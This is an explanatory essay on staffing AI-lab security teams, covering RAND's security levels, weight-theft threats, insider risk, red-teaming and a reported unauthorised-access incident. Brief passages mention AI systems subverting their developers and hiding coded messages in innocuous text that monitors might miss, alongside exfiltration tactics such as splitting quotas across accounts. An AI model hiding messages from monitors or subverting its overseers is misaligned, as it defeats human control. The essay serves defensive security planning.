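# Recruiting experienced information security professionals to protect AI models

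## What is the advice, and what is it meant to protect?

AI companies should protect their models by recruiting people who already work in information security, because those people can learn what they need about AI faster than AI specialists can learn security. Information security, or infosec, means protecting information and the systems that hold it from unauthorised access, use, change or destruction. Banks, hospitals, software companies and governments all employ infosec professionals, most of whom have never worked on AI.

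The advice appears most plainly in *AI security*, a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people find socially valuable careers. It tells job-seekers that the work is a "much better fit if you already have" infosec experience. The review covers model theft, stopping AI systems from subverting the companies that run them, and checking that states keep to agreements about AI. The argument began with theft, a threat researchers have described in some detail.

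### Why steal a model's weights?

A large language model is a long series of arithmetic operations. Engineers design the arrangement of these operations, called the architecture. The numbers used in the operations, called the model weights, come from training, in which computers repeatedly adjust them to make the model better at predicting a huge body of text. A leading model's weights fill terabytes of storage, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

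RAND, a US research organisation, devoted its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) entirely to weights, largely because they are so expensive to produce. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. At that rate, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words. Both models date from 2023, but the figures give a sense of how much more it costs to train a model than to run it. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, said in a podcast interview that a thief probably saves even more than the training cost, which leaves out talent and infrastructure (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). A thief would still need computers,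 some skill in machine learning and knowledge of the architecture, but Nevo thought these minor compared with the cost of producing the weights.

A thief also escapes the developer's controls. A company that sells access to a model normally keeps the weights on its own servers and handles customers' requests there, so it can watch for misuse and cut people off. It can't do either to someone running a stolen copy on their own machines. With further training, the thief can also undo whatever good behavior the developer trained into the model, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, says in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) that the new owner can "train that right out".

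There is little public evidence about how likely such a theft is. In August 2024 Nevo could point to two capable models whose weights had leaked, Meta's Llama in 2023 and Miqu, from the French company Mistral, in 2024. Neither developer had guarded its model closely. Meta was giving Llama to almost anyone who asked, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an overenthusiastic employee of a client. So the concern is based less on past thefts of AI models than on what states have stolen elsewhere. Nevo's main example was the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers linked to Russian intelligence tampered with the updates of a widely used network management product. They planted hidden access in 18,000 organisations, then picked more than 200 of them, including the Pentagon and Microsoft, for closer attention. Investigators later estimated that the attackers had gone undetected for about 14 months.

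Nevo thought stolen weights could still be misused after a better model came out, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has moved on. For economic competition between countries, he partly accepted that stolen weights lose their value quickly, since a better model will be released within a few months, but he thought a theft might still give the thief years of advantage.

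A more awkward objection is that a determined state will get the weights whatever a company does, so hiring more defenders would achieve little. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours put a version of this to Karnofsky, suggesting that perhaps an enormous effort would raise the cost of a theft to a billion dollars, which a major power could easily pay. Karnofsky replied that difficult operations often fail, and that a delay of some months could matter a great deal if AI is advancing fast. That seems right, but it makes the value of security depend on what the defenders do with the extra time. It also means that any claim to be "secure" needs to specify against which attackers.

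Model weights are fairly defensible because the files are large, which makes it easier to notice someone copying them out, and because most staff can use a model without needing to read the whole file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) addresses the harder problem of protecting techniques and know-how, such as a model's architecture, that an engineer can remember and take elsewhere. A person could pass on some of this knowledge in a brief conversation, so a company could lose it even if its weights were perfectly secure.

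### RAND's five security levels

RAND answers the "against whom" question with a scale from SL1 to SL5, based on the strongest kind of attack that a system could probably withstand. The right-hand column below gives Nevo's rough description, from the interview, of what each kind of attacker might bring.

| Level | What the system can probably withstand | What the attacker may bring |
|---|---|---|
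| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks | A capable individual, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Dozens of people and up to $1 million, or an employee's existing access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Perhaps thousands of people, $1 billion and a technical lead of years |

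The "insiders" at SL3 are people with legitimate access who steal or leak what they can reach. They differ from crime syndicates in skills and resources, but Nevo expected both groups to get past a system's first line of defence, which insiders are already behind. Many of the same defences therefore work against both, at a roughly similar cost, so RAND put them at the same level.

RAND also lists a minimum set of protective measures for every level, and from SL3 upwards the lists include experience that the security team should have. The measures come from the literature and from interviews with about thirty experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore best read as informed judgement.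 RAND concluded in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5.

AI companies do not publish where they stand on the scale. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs (companies training models at or near the limit of current capability) were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on parts of SL4. If she was roughly right, the labs were then still some way from being able to withstand even routine operations by a capable state.

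### How the advice changed

The advice to recruit experienced people is fairly new. Seven years earlier, largely the same group of advisers and funders recommended nearly the opposite.

In 2019 Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, published *Information security careers for GCR reduction*. They wrote it for people already worried about global catastrophic risks (GCRs), disasters on the scale of a severe engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond human control. They expected states to try to steal advanced AI and thought the field would have too few defenders who took that threat seriously, so they suggested that some readers train in security.

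Their own trouble hiring was a large part of the reason. Open Philanthropy had begun looking in February 2018 for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded, and still had nobody when the two wrote. Senior people in the field kept telling them it was a seller's market. Good candidates could run large teams at big technology companies for six- to seven-figure pay, while Open Philanthropy was offering an unusual job with less prestige and no standard title. It also knew too little about security to judge applicants well, and was wary of giving a stranger access to sensitive information.

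This episode is limited evidence about how a frontier lab would fare in hiring a security engineer, because it involved one organisation trying to fill an unusual role, an adviser to several small grantees. Still, in the discussion under the post, someone replying on Open Philanthropy's behalf said it had been hard to find experienced experts who readily adapted their thinking to unfamiliar threat models, meaning different assumptions about who might attack and why. The difficulty was getting experienced professionals to grasp the new context, which the 2026 review treats as the easy part.

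Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested training on a top industry team, such as security at Google or another major technology company, and "maybe" at a government agency such as America's NSA or Britain's GCHQ. They thought the path was most promising for people with a technical background who could train "relatively quickly", but they did not say how long training would take. They expected it to be very challenging, and did not know what it would involve or how many people would succeed. One reader said the post had led them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google, but six months is the length of that placement, not an estimate of how long it takes to become good at the job.

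They had a small field in mind and estimated current demand at roughly 3 to 15 people, mostly in AI, with more than 25 likely within ten years and more than 75 "plausible". As a loose comparison, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 91 infosec vacancies in March 2025, including both junior and senior posts.

One commenter had already suggested that it might be worth persuading people well advanced in infosec to care about catastrophic risks. The commenter, who had once tried to hire a security officer, suspected that simply following the career path was less likely to make someone good at security than at machine learning. The commenter called these claims bold and unsubstantiated, and for some years the published advice recommended the opposite approach.

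In May 2022 a member of the security team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and a researcher in AI governance renewed the appeal to the same community. They asked its members to prioritise security, and urged AI labs to build strong protections early because security is hard to add later. Jarrah Bloomfield then wrote a full career review for 80,000 Hours, a guide for beginners that appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the community's main discussion site, in January 2023. Bloomfield described one route through a computing degree and an entry-level security job, and another for people with only some IT or coding experience, who might start on a help desk and move into security. Either way, the newcomer would spend a few years learning at a well-run organisation before moving to one that does especially important work. The hope was to see "more altruistically motivated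 candidates" enter the field.

An exchange under the forum copy of that review helps explain why motivation mattered so much. A reader asked why organisations could not hire ordinary security professionals and explain their concerns to them. The reply described the security chief of a large technology company who, when told how much harm stolen AI could do to the world, suggested that AI labs buy cyber insurance, which would protect only the labs' finances. The person telling the story thought the chief was not callous, only unused to thinking about damage beyond the company. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates the worry behind the early advice, which was that an expert might do a very good job of protecting the wrong thing.

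The emphasis had shifted by August 2024, when Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that there was "an enormous need" for more people who understand cyber and physical security well, particularly those willing to prepare for future models rather than carry on with business as usual. He mentioned technical and policy jobs in labs, governments and research organisations. He did not call for experienced practitioners over newcomers, and someone who retrained and came to understand security well would also fit his description.

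The plan in 2019 was to turn people who worried about AI into security professionals, but now it is to interest existing security professionals in AI. The 2026 review by 80,000 Hours makes this change explicit by recommending the path to "those with security experience" and describing knowledge of AI systems as helpful but emphatically not required. Funders and training providers have begun to take the same approach. *The AI infrastructure security shortlist*, a post from a grantmaker, offers funding for projects that train security engineers in AI risk, and in 2026 *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* advertised a seven-day AI security bootcamp open to experienced security professionals.

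The advice may have changed because the hiring problem of 2018 has eased, though this is inference. Open Philanthropy was offering an obscure advisory post, while a frontier lab in 2026 can offer high pay and well-known technical problems. Another plausible reason is that a plan requiring several years of training looks worse to anyone who expects dangerous models soon, and the 2026 review does stress urgency.

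The reversal is only partial. Zabel and Muehlhauser's post also invited people who already had security experience to get in touch, and the 2026 review keeps a section for people early in their careers and extends its recommendation to anyone who "can build experience quickly". A dissenting post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *We need non cybersecurity people too*, argues that capable technologists from outside security make an enormous difference, because they know the fundamentals and build systems that others can then secure. On this view, an organisation with an IT team and one security specialist is likely to be safer than one with a whole security team and no other technologists.

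## Which parts of protecting model weights call for security experience?

Much of protecting weights is ordinary IT. Installing updates promptly, encrypting laptops and requiring two-factor authentication all appear at the lower levels of RAND's scale, and a good systems administrator can do them. A team facing stronger attackers also needs people who have dealt with such attackers before, and RAND tried to specify how many people and what kind.

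For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in information security), six government national security staff who specialised in infosec, six prominent figures in the infosec industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs, and two insider threat specialists. The researchers also read academic papers, government guidance, commercial security reports and press coverage. They compiled 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, asked the experts how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each, and held workshops where the experts could debate the scores. They then placed each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly mount the attack it guards against.

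This scoring could not determine how many staff a team needs, because staffing isn't a defense against any single attack. RAND instead consulted the experts repeatedly about staffing, and it gives no calculation behind its numbers. Twenty-two of the 32 experts worked in some kind of security, and people tend to rate their own kind of experience highly. They also know the work, so this possible bias calls for only some caution.

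### What RAND asks of a security team

The table below summarises the requirements. Advanced persistent threats (APTs) are skilled, well-funded attackers, often backed by a state, who pursue a chosen target over a long time. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Level | Size and availability | Experience and authority |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Possibly one person | Can handle a rudimentary breach |
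| SL2 | A qualified team on call at all hours, in-house or external | Can respond to security breaches |
| SL3 | At least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger | At least one person with hands-on experience of APTs at the level of a capable state, in attack or defence; experience from several leading organisations |
| SL4 | About 100 people or more | At least ten people with hands-on APT experience, covering both attack and defence; a significant number who can find important new zero-days; the power to refuse compromises on security |
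| SL5 | No new figure | A dedicated team of top talent searching for zero-days and other flaws that matter to the system |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, so the 5% rule at SL3 also applies at SL4. For a company of more than 2,000 people, that rule requires a bigger team than SL4's figure of 100.

At SL2, RAND worries most about blind spots. The defences are well known, but defenders must apply all of them everywhere. A careful newcomer could probably do much of this from published guidance. From SL3 upwards, RAND tells defenders to assume that the attacker has some unexpected access or ability, and a checklist is less useful for that.

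Even so, the demand for APT experience is lower than the advice to job-seekers might suggest. It amounts to one person in a team of 24 at SL3, and ten in a team of 100 at SL4. The rest of the team can't all be beginners, since RAND also wants experience from several leading organisations and, at SL4, a good number of top experts. But the requirements allow many members to have retrained from software engineering or AI research.

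RAND recorded what experts think a team needs. It did not compare experienced hires with retrained ones, so it does not estimate how much worse a retrained team would do. At SL4 and SL5, where the staffing demands are heaviest, its experts disagreed most about the measures that would do the most harm to a company's productivity, collaboration and culture.

Experience with state attackers may still be worth hiring for, because much of what those attackers can do is not public. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an older example, differential cryptanalysis, a method that breaks most of the encryption schemes designed before it. Researchers published it in the late 1980s, but IBM later disclosed that it had found the method in the mid-1970s and that the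 NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, already knew about it then. Someone who has worked against state attackers, or for them, has seen some of the unpublished methods that a course can't teach. That knowledge goes out of date, though, and the person may not be free to share it.

The requirement for people who can find zero-days has weakened, because AI models can now find them too. In April 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that Anthropic had used Mythos to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla had used a preview of the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. A lab with such a model may need fewer people who can find flaws by hand, but it still needs people who can judge which flaws matter and repair them safely. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security,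 told Quiroz-Gutierrez that AI makes attacks much easier for people with some technical background who used to get stuck. AI presumably helps retrained defenders in the same way.

### What has changed at SL5

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach, partly because suitable equipment was lacking, and expected that a company would probably need help from the national security community to achieve it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) qualifies the judgement about feasibility, concluding that companies can build SL5 facilities today with proven technologies if the facilities only run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, joins them with devices that let data through in only one direction, and uses mathematical proof to check critical components. Because the design also requires fixed software, limited connections and tight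 restrictions on who can enter, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND was still urging others to begin detailed design and prototyping when the report was published.

A lab also has to protect a model during training and research, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers that work too. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants frontier labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft sorts staff into five tiers of sensitivity, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher tier. Only people in the top tier could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they could not work there alone.

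Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance programme, but leave open whether it is strong enough. Labs are therefore still expected to need government help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. The version published by the US think tank IFP would assign part of the work on auditing software to the NSA and to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

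More of the necessary knowledge is also being written down. A July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards agency, included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the SL5 draft. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) was open for public comment until late September. Written standards should make the work easier for newcomers to learn. But SL5 also calls for skills in secure construction, chip design and staff vetting, which someone who has spent ten years defending a retailer's network may never have needed. Experience in those areas is more likely to come from government, defence contractors or hardware companies than from a typical infosec career.

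### Deciding who can reach the weights

Limiting what insiders can do is harder than it sounds. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a lab should first bring every copy of the weights into one system that controls and records access, then reduce the number of people who can read the full file, and then give everyone else ways to use the weights without being able to copy the file. In 2024, he thought hundreds of people still had access even at the labs that took security most seriously.

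To show why numbers matter, he imagined a chief executive with 50 employees, each 98% certain not to leak the weights. If each person's decision is independent of everyone else's, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

That leaves a 64% chance of at least one leak. The chance that nobody leaks rises to 0.98^10, or about 82%, with 10 people and falls to about 0.2% with 300.

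The 36% figure depends on the strong assumption that people leak independently of one another. Colleagues may share a grievance, or one recruit may bring in another. If the people who would leak tend to do so together, the chance of no leak is higher than 36%, even though each person is still 98% trustworthy. Nevo also chose the 98% for illustration and attached no period of time to it. The result depends heavily on that choice. If each person were 99.9% trustworthy, the chance that all 50 would keep the secret would be about 95%. But no employer can tell a 98% trustworthy employee from a 99.9% trustworthy one, which is a good argument for keeping the number of people who could leak small.

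Trust is especially hard to judge because a good recruiter rarely offers an outright bribe. Nevo said an intelligence service is more likely to build a story around what the employee already believes. The recruiter may pose as a journalist who wants to report on a model's abilities, or as someone trying to slow AI down. The early requests seem harmless, but the recruiter can later blackmail the employee for having met them. RAND estimated that the most capable SL3 attackers would have a 60 to 80% chance of getting useful help through bribery or persuasion at an average technology company with basic security.

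Someone who has run an insider threat programme will know these patterns, and that colleagues often provide the best warning. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of exfiltrating information, in which people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. A newcomer can learn this from the study, but getting staff to report a friend without making the whole office suspicious is harder and probably takes practice.

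Cutting access also hinders the many engineers and researchers who need the weights for their jobs. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a lab could not be secure unless it cut the number of people with access to something like the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, unworkable or not worth it. RAND's compromise at SL3 allows up to 50 people direct access on an isolated network and lets up to 100 people run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out.

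Designing those limits takes what security professionals call a security mindset, the habit of asking how someone who ignores the rules could make a system fail. For example, RAND points out that an insider could extract the whole model by repeatedly running a function that returns only a single weight.

Output limits can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte and each approved researcher may extract one gigabyte a month, a quota RAND suggests. One researcher would need more than 80 years to copy the model, but an attacker who controlled 50 such accounts, RAND's example of a maximum, would need only 20 months. RAND also warns that a thief may not need the whole file, since compressed models still work well, and advises labs to assume that the useful part is a tenth of the full size or less. At a tenth, the attacker with 50 accounts would need two months. Whoever sets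 the quota has to anticipate both the use of many accounts and compression.

An AI researcher who retrained in security would have some advantages here, because they would already know how far a model can be shrunk and still work, and which kinds of access their colleagues really need. An infosec veteran would have to learn both or ask. This task seems to suit a mixed team better than researchers or security veterans alone.

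### Attacking one's own company

A red team is a group authorised to attack an organisation's defences to find their weaknesses. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that labs need red-team tests because nobody has a good way of showing from first principles that a system is secure, and one badly written line of code can undermine all the rest. But he warned that a poor test gives a false sense of security. A test's value depends on how closely the red team resembles the attacker the company fears.

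The team needs talent, time, money and tools, as well as people who can break into buildings, manipulate employees and hack computers. No company can afford to replicate a state intelligence service, so Nevo suggested giving the team a head start. The company might hand over some login details, explain how its defences work, or issue a few "cards" that each let the team past one barrier, as if it had used a zero-day. These advantages stand in for a real attacker's resources, so if the team reaches the weights, the company can't object that a real attacker would have lacked them.

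The red team should be allowed to try physical break-ins and to approach staff, within ethical limits, and the security staff should not know what the team is doing. Nevo also wanted the team's pay to depend partly on success, defined to match what the company actually worries about. Some companies had told him that red teams always got in but that the defenders always spotted them, which proves little about detection if nobody paid the red teams to stay hidden.

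Some of RAND's most explicit requirements for experience concern red teams. At SL3, RAND calls for an elite external team with a proven record of finding flaws, and suggests people like those who have worked at Google's Project Zero, which looks for zero-day vulnerabilities. At SL4, the team must also have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. These requirements apply to outside contractors, so a lab can get much of this experience without hiring employees who have it. The lab still needs someone who can choose a good team, tell whether the test was realistic and fix the flaws the team finds. A lab whose security staff were all new to the field might have the same trouble judging red teams that Open Philanthropy had judging applicants in 2018.

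An agreed specification for red-teaming would help such a buyer. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second among the field's most cost-effective priorities. That suggests buyers still depend heavily on their own judgement. Gekker and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest. Three of them, including Gekker, work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND had independent reviewers check whether those interests had influenced the recommendations.

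### The Mythos Preview incident

Attackers don't always need elite skills to get past a company's security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and limited it to about 40 companies so they could strengthen their security before a wider release. On the same day a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access, according to a Bloomberg report that Quiroz-Gutierrez summarised in *Fortune*. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access. They guessed the model's online location with the help of information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

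SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that its own systems were affected.

The group used the model on servers it did not control, so Anthropic could in principle cut off its access, and none of these accounts describes a theft of weights. The security practice at issue was an ordinary one, controlling contractors' access. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes the group's techniques as ordinary and well known. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* criticizes the use of vendor environments instead of technical controls to restrict access. RAND had included reviews of vendors' security at SL2. At SL3, it also required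 any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the lab itself.

Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. Nevo's reasoning about the number of people with access is the same, but for a smaller group.

Security teams at banks and hospitals routinely control what contractors can access, so an experienced hire could help with this while knowing very little about AI. The work is also well documented, and a diligent newcomer could learn it. Having experienced staff does not guarantee that a lab will prevent a breach. A month before the incident, Thiergart and colleagues had thanked Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for contributing to the SL5 draft, so the company already had senior security staff when someone got in through a contractor.

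## Is AI easier to learn than security?

The advice to recruit experienced security professionals depends on how much AI a defender needs to know compared with how much security. The broader claim that AI as a field is easier to learn than security would be hard to defend, since machine learning researchers often spend years on a doctorate, while plenty of people start in security from an IT help desk.

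80,000 Hours gives three reasons to favour security professionals learning AI over AI specialists learning security. First, the AI knowledge is mostly conceptual and people can teach it to themselves, while the security problems are hard enough to keep a world-class engineer interested. Second, learning to think like an attacker takes time and practice, and the work is too urgent to wait for AI specialists to do so. Third, most leaders in AI safety have little hands-on security experience, so they need colleagues who have it and can tell them when they are reinventing something. These are judgements, and 80,000 Hours gives no figures for how long either subject takes to learn.

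### How much AI does a defender need?

Someone protecting a model's weights has to know what the files are, where copies are stored, and which people and programs need to read them. An experienced engineer could probably learn this in a few weeks.

Some support comes from Nova DasSarma, who was Anthropic's lead systems architect when she spoke to 80,000 Hours in March 2022. She was responsible for the company's security and its computing clusters. She said applicants didn't need much background in machine learning, because a really strong software engineer could pick it up, and that the machine learning was sometimes "pretty easy compared to the software engineering problems".

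This is good evidence that people can learn AI on the job. But DasSarma was comparing machine learning with software engineering, not with security, and the quick learners she had in mind were software engineers. For security jobs, she said it was "pretty important" to have worked with a large system, but she didn't ask for years in a security team. She said that "very broad backgrounds" could apply and that a creative mindset mattered most.

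Her own career fits that description. She studied information systems and classics, ran computer systems for university research teams, and then worked as a data engineer at several technology companies. The interview mentions no job as a security specialist before Anthropic. So Anthropic, which became one of the leading labs, entrusted its security to someone whose experience was in building and running large systems.

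Anthropic was only a year or two old, though, and DasSarma said there was still a lot of "low-hanging fruit" in making its security more systematic. She also thought that if anyone built a human-level AI then, somebody would steal it. A good systems engineer who can make the first big improvements may still not be the right person to defend against a foreign intelligence service four years later.

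Knowing enough about AI to start work is also different from understanding it well. 80,000 Hours considers people who combine deep security experience with a real understanding of modern machine learning among the hardest to find. If that understanding came quickly, experienced practitioners could end the shortage within months by acquiring it. Perhaps few of them have tried, but it seems more likely that they can pick up the conceptual knowledge quickly and need longer to develop a real understanding.

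How much a security professional needs to know about AI depends on the job. A network engineer can restrict traffic out of a data centre without knowing how training works, but someone trying to stop a model from subverting its developer needs to know more. 80,000 Hours warns that a model might hide coded messages in innocuous text, and that systems designed to monitor employees might miss them. An AI researcher who retrained in security would have a head start on that problem.

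### How long does security take to learn?

ISC2 (2025), a membership body that certifies security professionals, surveyed 929 managers of entry-level or junior security staff in six countries. Of these, 81% said it took less than a year to train an entry-level recruit to handle tasks independently, and most of those said four to nine months. ISC2 also certifies beginners, so it has an interest in making the profession look accessible, but the estimate is believable for routine work. A software engineer who already understands networks and operating systems might need less time.

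There seems to be no comparable figure for senior work, such as leading a defence against state hackers. ISC2's best-known certificate, the CISSP, requires five years of paid experience, but that requirement doesn't measure how long it takes to become good at the job. Managers don't always apply such rules sensibly either, and about a third of those in the survey wanted entry-level candidates to have a CISSP already.

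Retraining into security is common. In a survey by ISACA (2025), an association for IT audit and security professionals, 46% of respondents said that more than half of their current security staff had come from other fields. Many of today's experienced practitioners must therefore once have been retrained generalists. The figure doesn't show how long they took to become good, or how many others tried and gave up.

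Hiring experienced people is often slow, which also weakens the argument from urgency. *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (SANS Institute, 2026), which summarizes a survey of 947 security leaders and recruiters, reports that 55% of senior hires take six months or longer. A lab could spend as long looking for a senior person as another employer spends training a beginner for basic tasks. The senior person would be far more capable, so this doesn't overturn the argument, but hiring for experience saves less time than it first appears.

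Someone who followed the 2019 advice and trained in security could have about seven years' experience by now. Whether it is too late to start today depends on how soon the theft of a model becomes catastrophic, which nobody knows. A lab could therefore hire experienced people for the jobs it can't leave empty while retraining some of its own engineers in security.

### Does experience produce a security mindset?

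A lot of security work is following rules, and someone can do that for years without thinking much about attackers. DasSarma explained the problem to 80,000 Hours with a joke about "fence post security", which is like putting a very tall fence post alone in a desert. A good security engineer tries to build an actual fence, because anyone who wants to get past a single post will walk around it, however tall it is.

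DasSarma's example of a fence post was compliance with SOC 2, a standard that auditors use to check how a company protects its customers' data. A company can complete every step and still be insecure, because attackers don't care about the steps. DasSarma had built software for financial products, and found that many of the people she dealt with at banks cared more about profit than about any security beyond compliance. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, complained that his bank would phone him about his account without first proving that it was the bank, and that the callers were baffled or annoyed when he objected.

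So a long career in security is only a rough sign of the mindset, and natural inclination doesn't fully explain it either. DasSarma described getting around the restrictions on her school's computers at about the age of 12 to play a game, which suggests a natural inclination. But she also thought that people learn computing mostly by doing it. She said it is easy to read about a technique and think it makes sense, but much harder to put it into practice. For beginners, she recommended "capture the flag" exercises, in which people legally break into systems set up for the purpose.

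Breaking into practice systems gives quicker and clearer feedback than many security jobs do, because the player either gets in or doesn't. An employee who maintains compliance records for ten years may never find out whether an attacker could have got in anyway. After a year of evenings spent on these exercises, a software engineer might be better than that employee at spotting weaknesses, but would know much less about how to run a company's defences.

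This suggests testing candidates for the mindset rather than counting their years in the field. A lab could give applicants a system and ask how they would get the weights out of it. However, the lab would still need at least one person who already knows the subject to judge the answers.

### Do AI specialists reinvent security?

The third reason is the easiest to believe, because AI researchers have made mistakes that security professionals learned to avoid long ago. In 2022, DasSarma was worried about a widely used environment for testing code written by AI models. Researchers have to run the code to see whether it works, and they should run it in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. She told 80,000 Hours that the environment had become something of an industry standard despite "pretty subpar" sandboxing. Weak sandboxing might let a model's code reach the network, which is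 risky when no human has checked the code.

Sandboxing is an old idea, and web browsers rely on it. A colleague with security experience would probably have raised the problem early, but DasSarma, whose background was in systems administration and data engineering, had noticed it too. The case supports having colleagues who know how to contain untrusted programs, and many people with that skill have never held a security job.

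A team also needs only a few well-placed veterans to avoid reinventing existing solutions. If researchers show their plans to an experienced colleague before they build, that one person can save dozens of others from wasted work. This justifies hiring some veterans, but it is a weak reason to prefer them for every post. Veterans also need to show their plans to colleagues who understand AI. The security chief who suggested that AI labs buy cyber insurance knew the profession well but had misunderstood what the labs were worried about.

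Jeffrey Ladish, who helped build Anthropic's security team, said in 2024 that money alone could not buy protection against the most capable states, because a lab also had to find people with the right expertise. But he also wanted many more people to join the discussion, and said "you don't need 20 years of experience to weigh in". He gave the example of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who could write a post about whether a proposed defence would work. Ladish was speaking on *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, an episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research.

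The remarks are consistent if proposing and criticising ideas takes less experience than running a defence. A newcomer's bad idea does little harm when others can read it and object, but far more when the newcomer is in charge of the network.

### Which jobs need a veteran?

In answer to another question, Ladish guessed that a lab could get perhaps 70% of what it needed from Google's top security people, and would have to develop the other 30% through new research. Security staff from an ordinary company might get it 20% of the way. He called this "a pretty wild guess", but since both groups were experienced, it suggests that he thought the kind of experience matters a lot.

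The leader of a security team probably does need to be a veteran. Leaders decide which risks to accept when they can't remove them all, and a talented engineer with one year of security work would have seen few incidents and made few of these decisions. Leaders also have to recognise a good recruit. Ladish asked how a company without expertise would know whom to hire, and Open Philanthropy had this problem in 2018. 80,000 Hours says AI security has far more junior than senior people, so someone who can direct others is especially valuable.

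Experience also seems decisive against state attackers, since much of what they do is secret, and RAND asks for at least a few people who have dealt with them. But state hackers try to stay hidden, so time in the job can teach less about them than it seems to. Ladish felt he understood ransomware gangs fairly well, because they announce themselves when they demand money. He told AXRP that he had in theory defended against state hackers, but that defenders don't always see what such attackers do. A defender who has seen no intrusion in ten years may have been very good, very lucky or unaware of one. People who have investigated state operations, or taken part in them, have probably learned more than people who only worked somewhere that a state might have attacked.

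Hardware is a third area where it would be hard to start from scratch. 80,000 Hours lists it among the most acute shortages, along with infrastructure security and the verification of agreements about AI. The work can involve packaging that reveals tampering, or chips that prove their identity with cryptography. Mistakes in a chip are difficult to correct after manufacture. But a chip designer who has never worked in infosec may have the useful experience. 80,000 Hours also tells newcomers that they can start well by quickly becoming expert in one narrow topic, such as a particular method of verifying hardware.

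Engineering skill may be enough for much of the remaining work. In 2022 DasSarma recommended that organisations give staff centrally managed laptops, let them sign in to everything through one system, and check a person's identity at every step instead of trusting anyone on the office network. Good infrastructure engineers can set all this up. She said infrastructure and security "run hand in hand", and that it was fairly easy for a software engineer to move into infrastructure. She made an exception for people who had run programs across large clusters of machines, because that experience was hard to get any other way.

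The dissenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a security adviser who mentors people on IT careers, goes further and argues that too many security specialists would be bad for security. Organisations working on AI risk are short of people to build and maintain their cloud systems, and security has to be built into those systems from the start. If the best infrastructure engineers all retrain as security specialists, more people will be looking for faults in systems that fewer people are available to build properly. The adviser also points out that technologists often move between specialities and that the boundaries between their jobs are unclear.

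That argument is convincing for a small organisation with a dozen staff and a few cloud accounts. A frontier lab already employs many excellent engineers, so it is less likely to lack people who can build. It may lack people whom those engineers will listen to when security slows them down. An engineer who has retrained in security might be good at persuading them, having written the same kind of code under the same deadlines.

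### What do AI agents change?

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could make experience either less or more valuable. They might let newcomers do what used to take years to learn, or they might take over the work newcomers do and leave the difficult judgements to people who have made them before.

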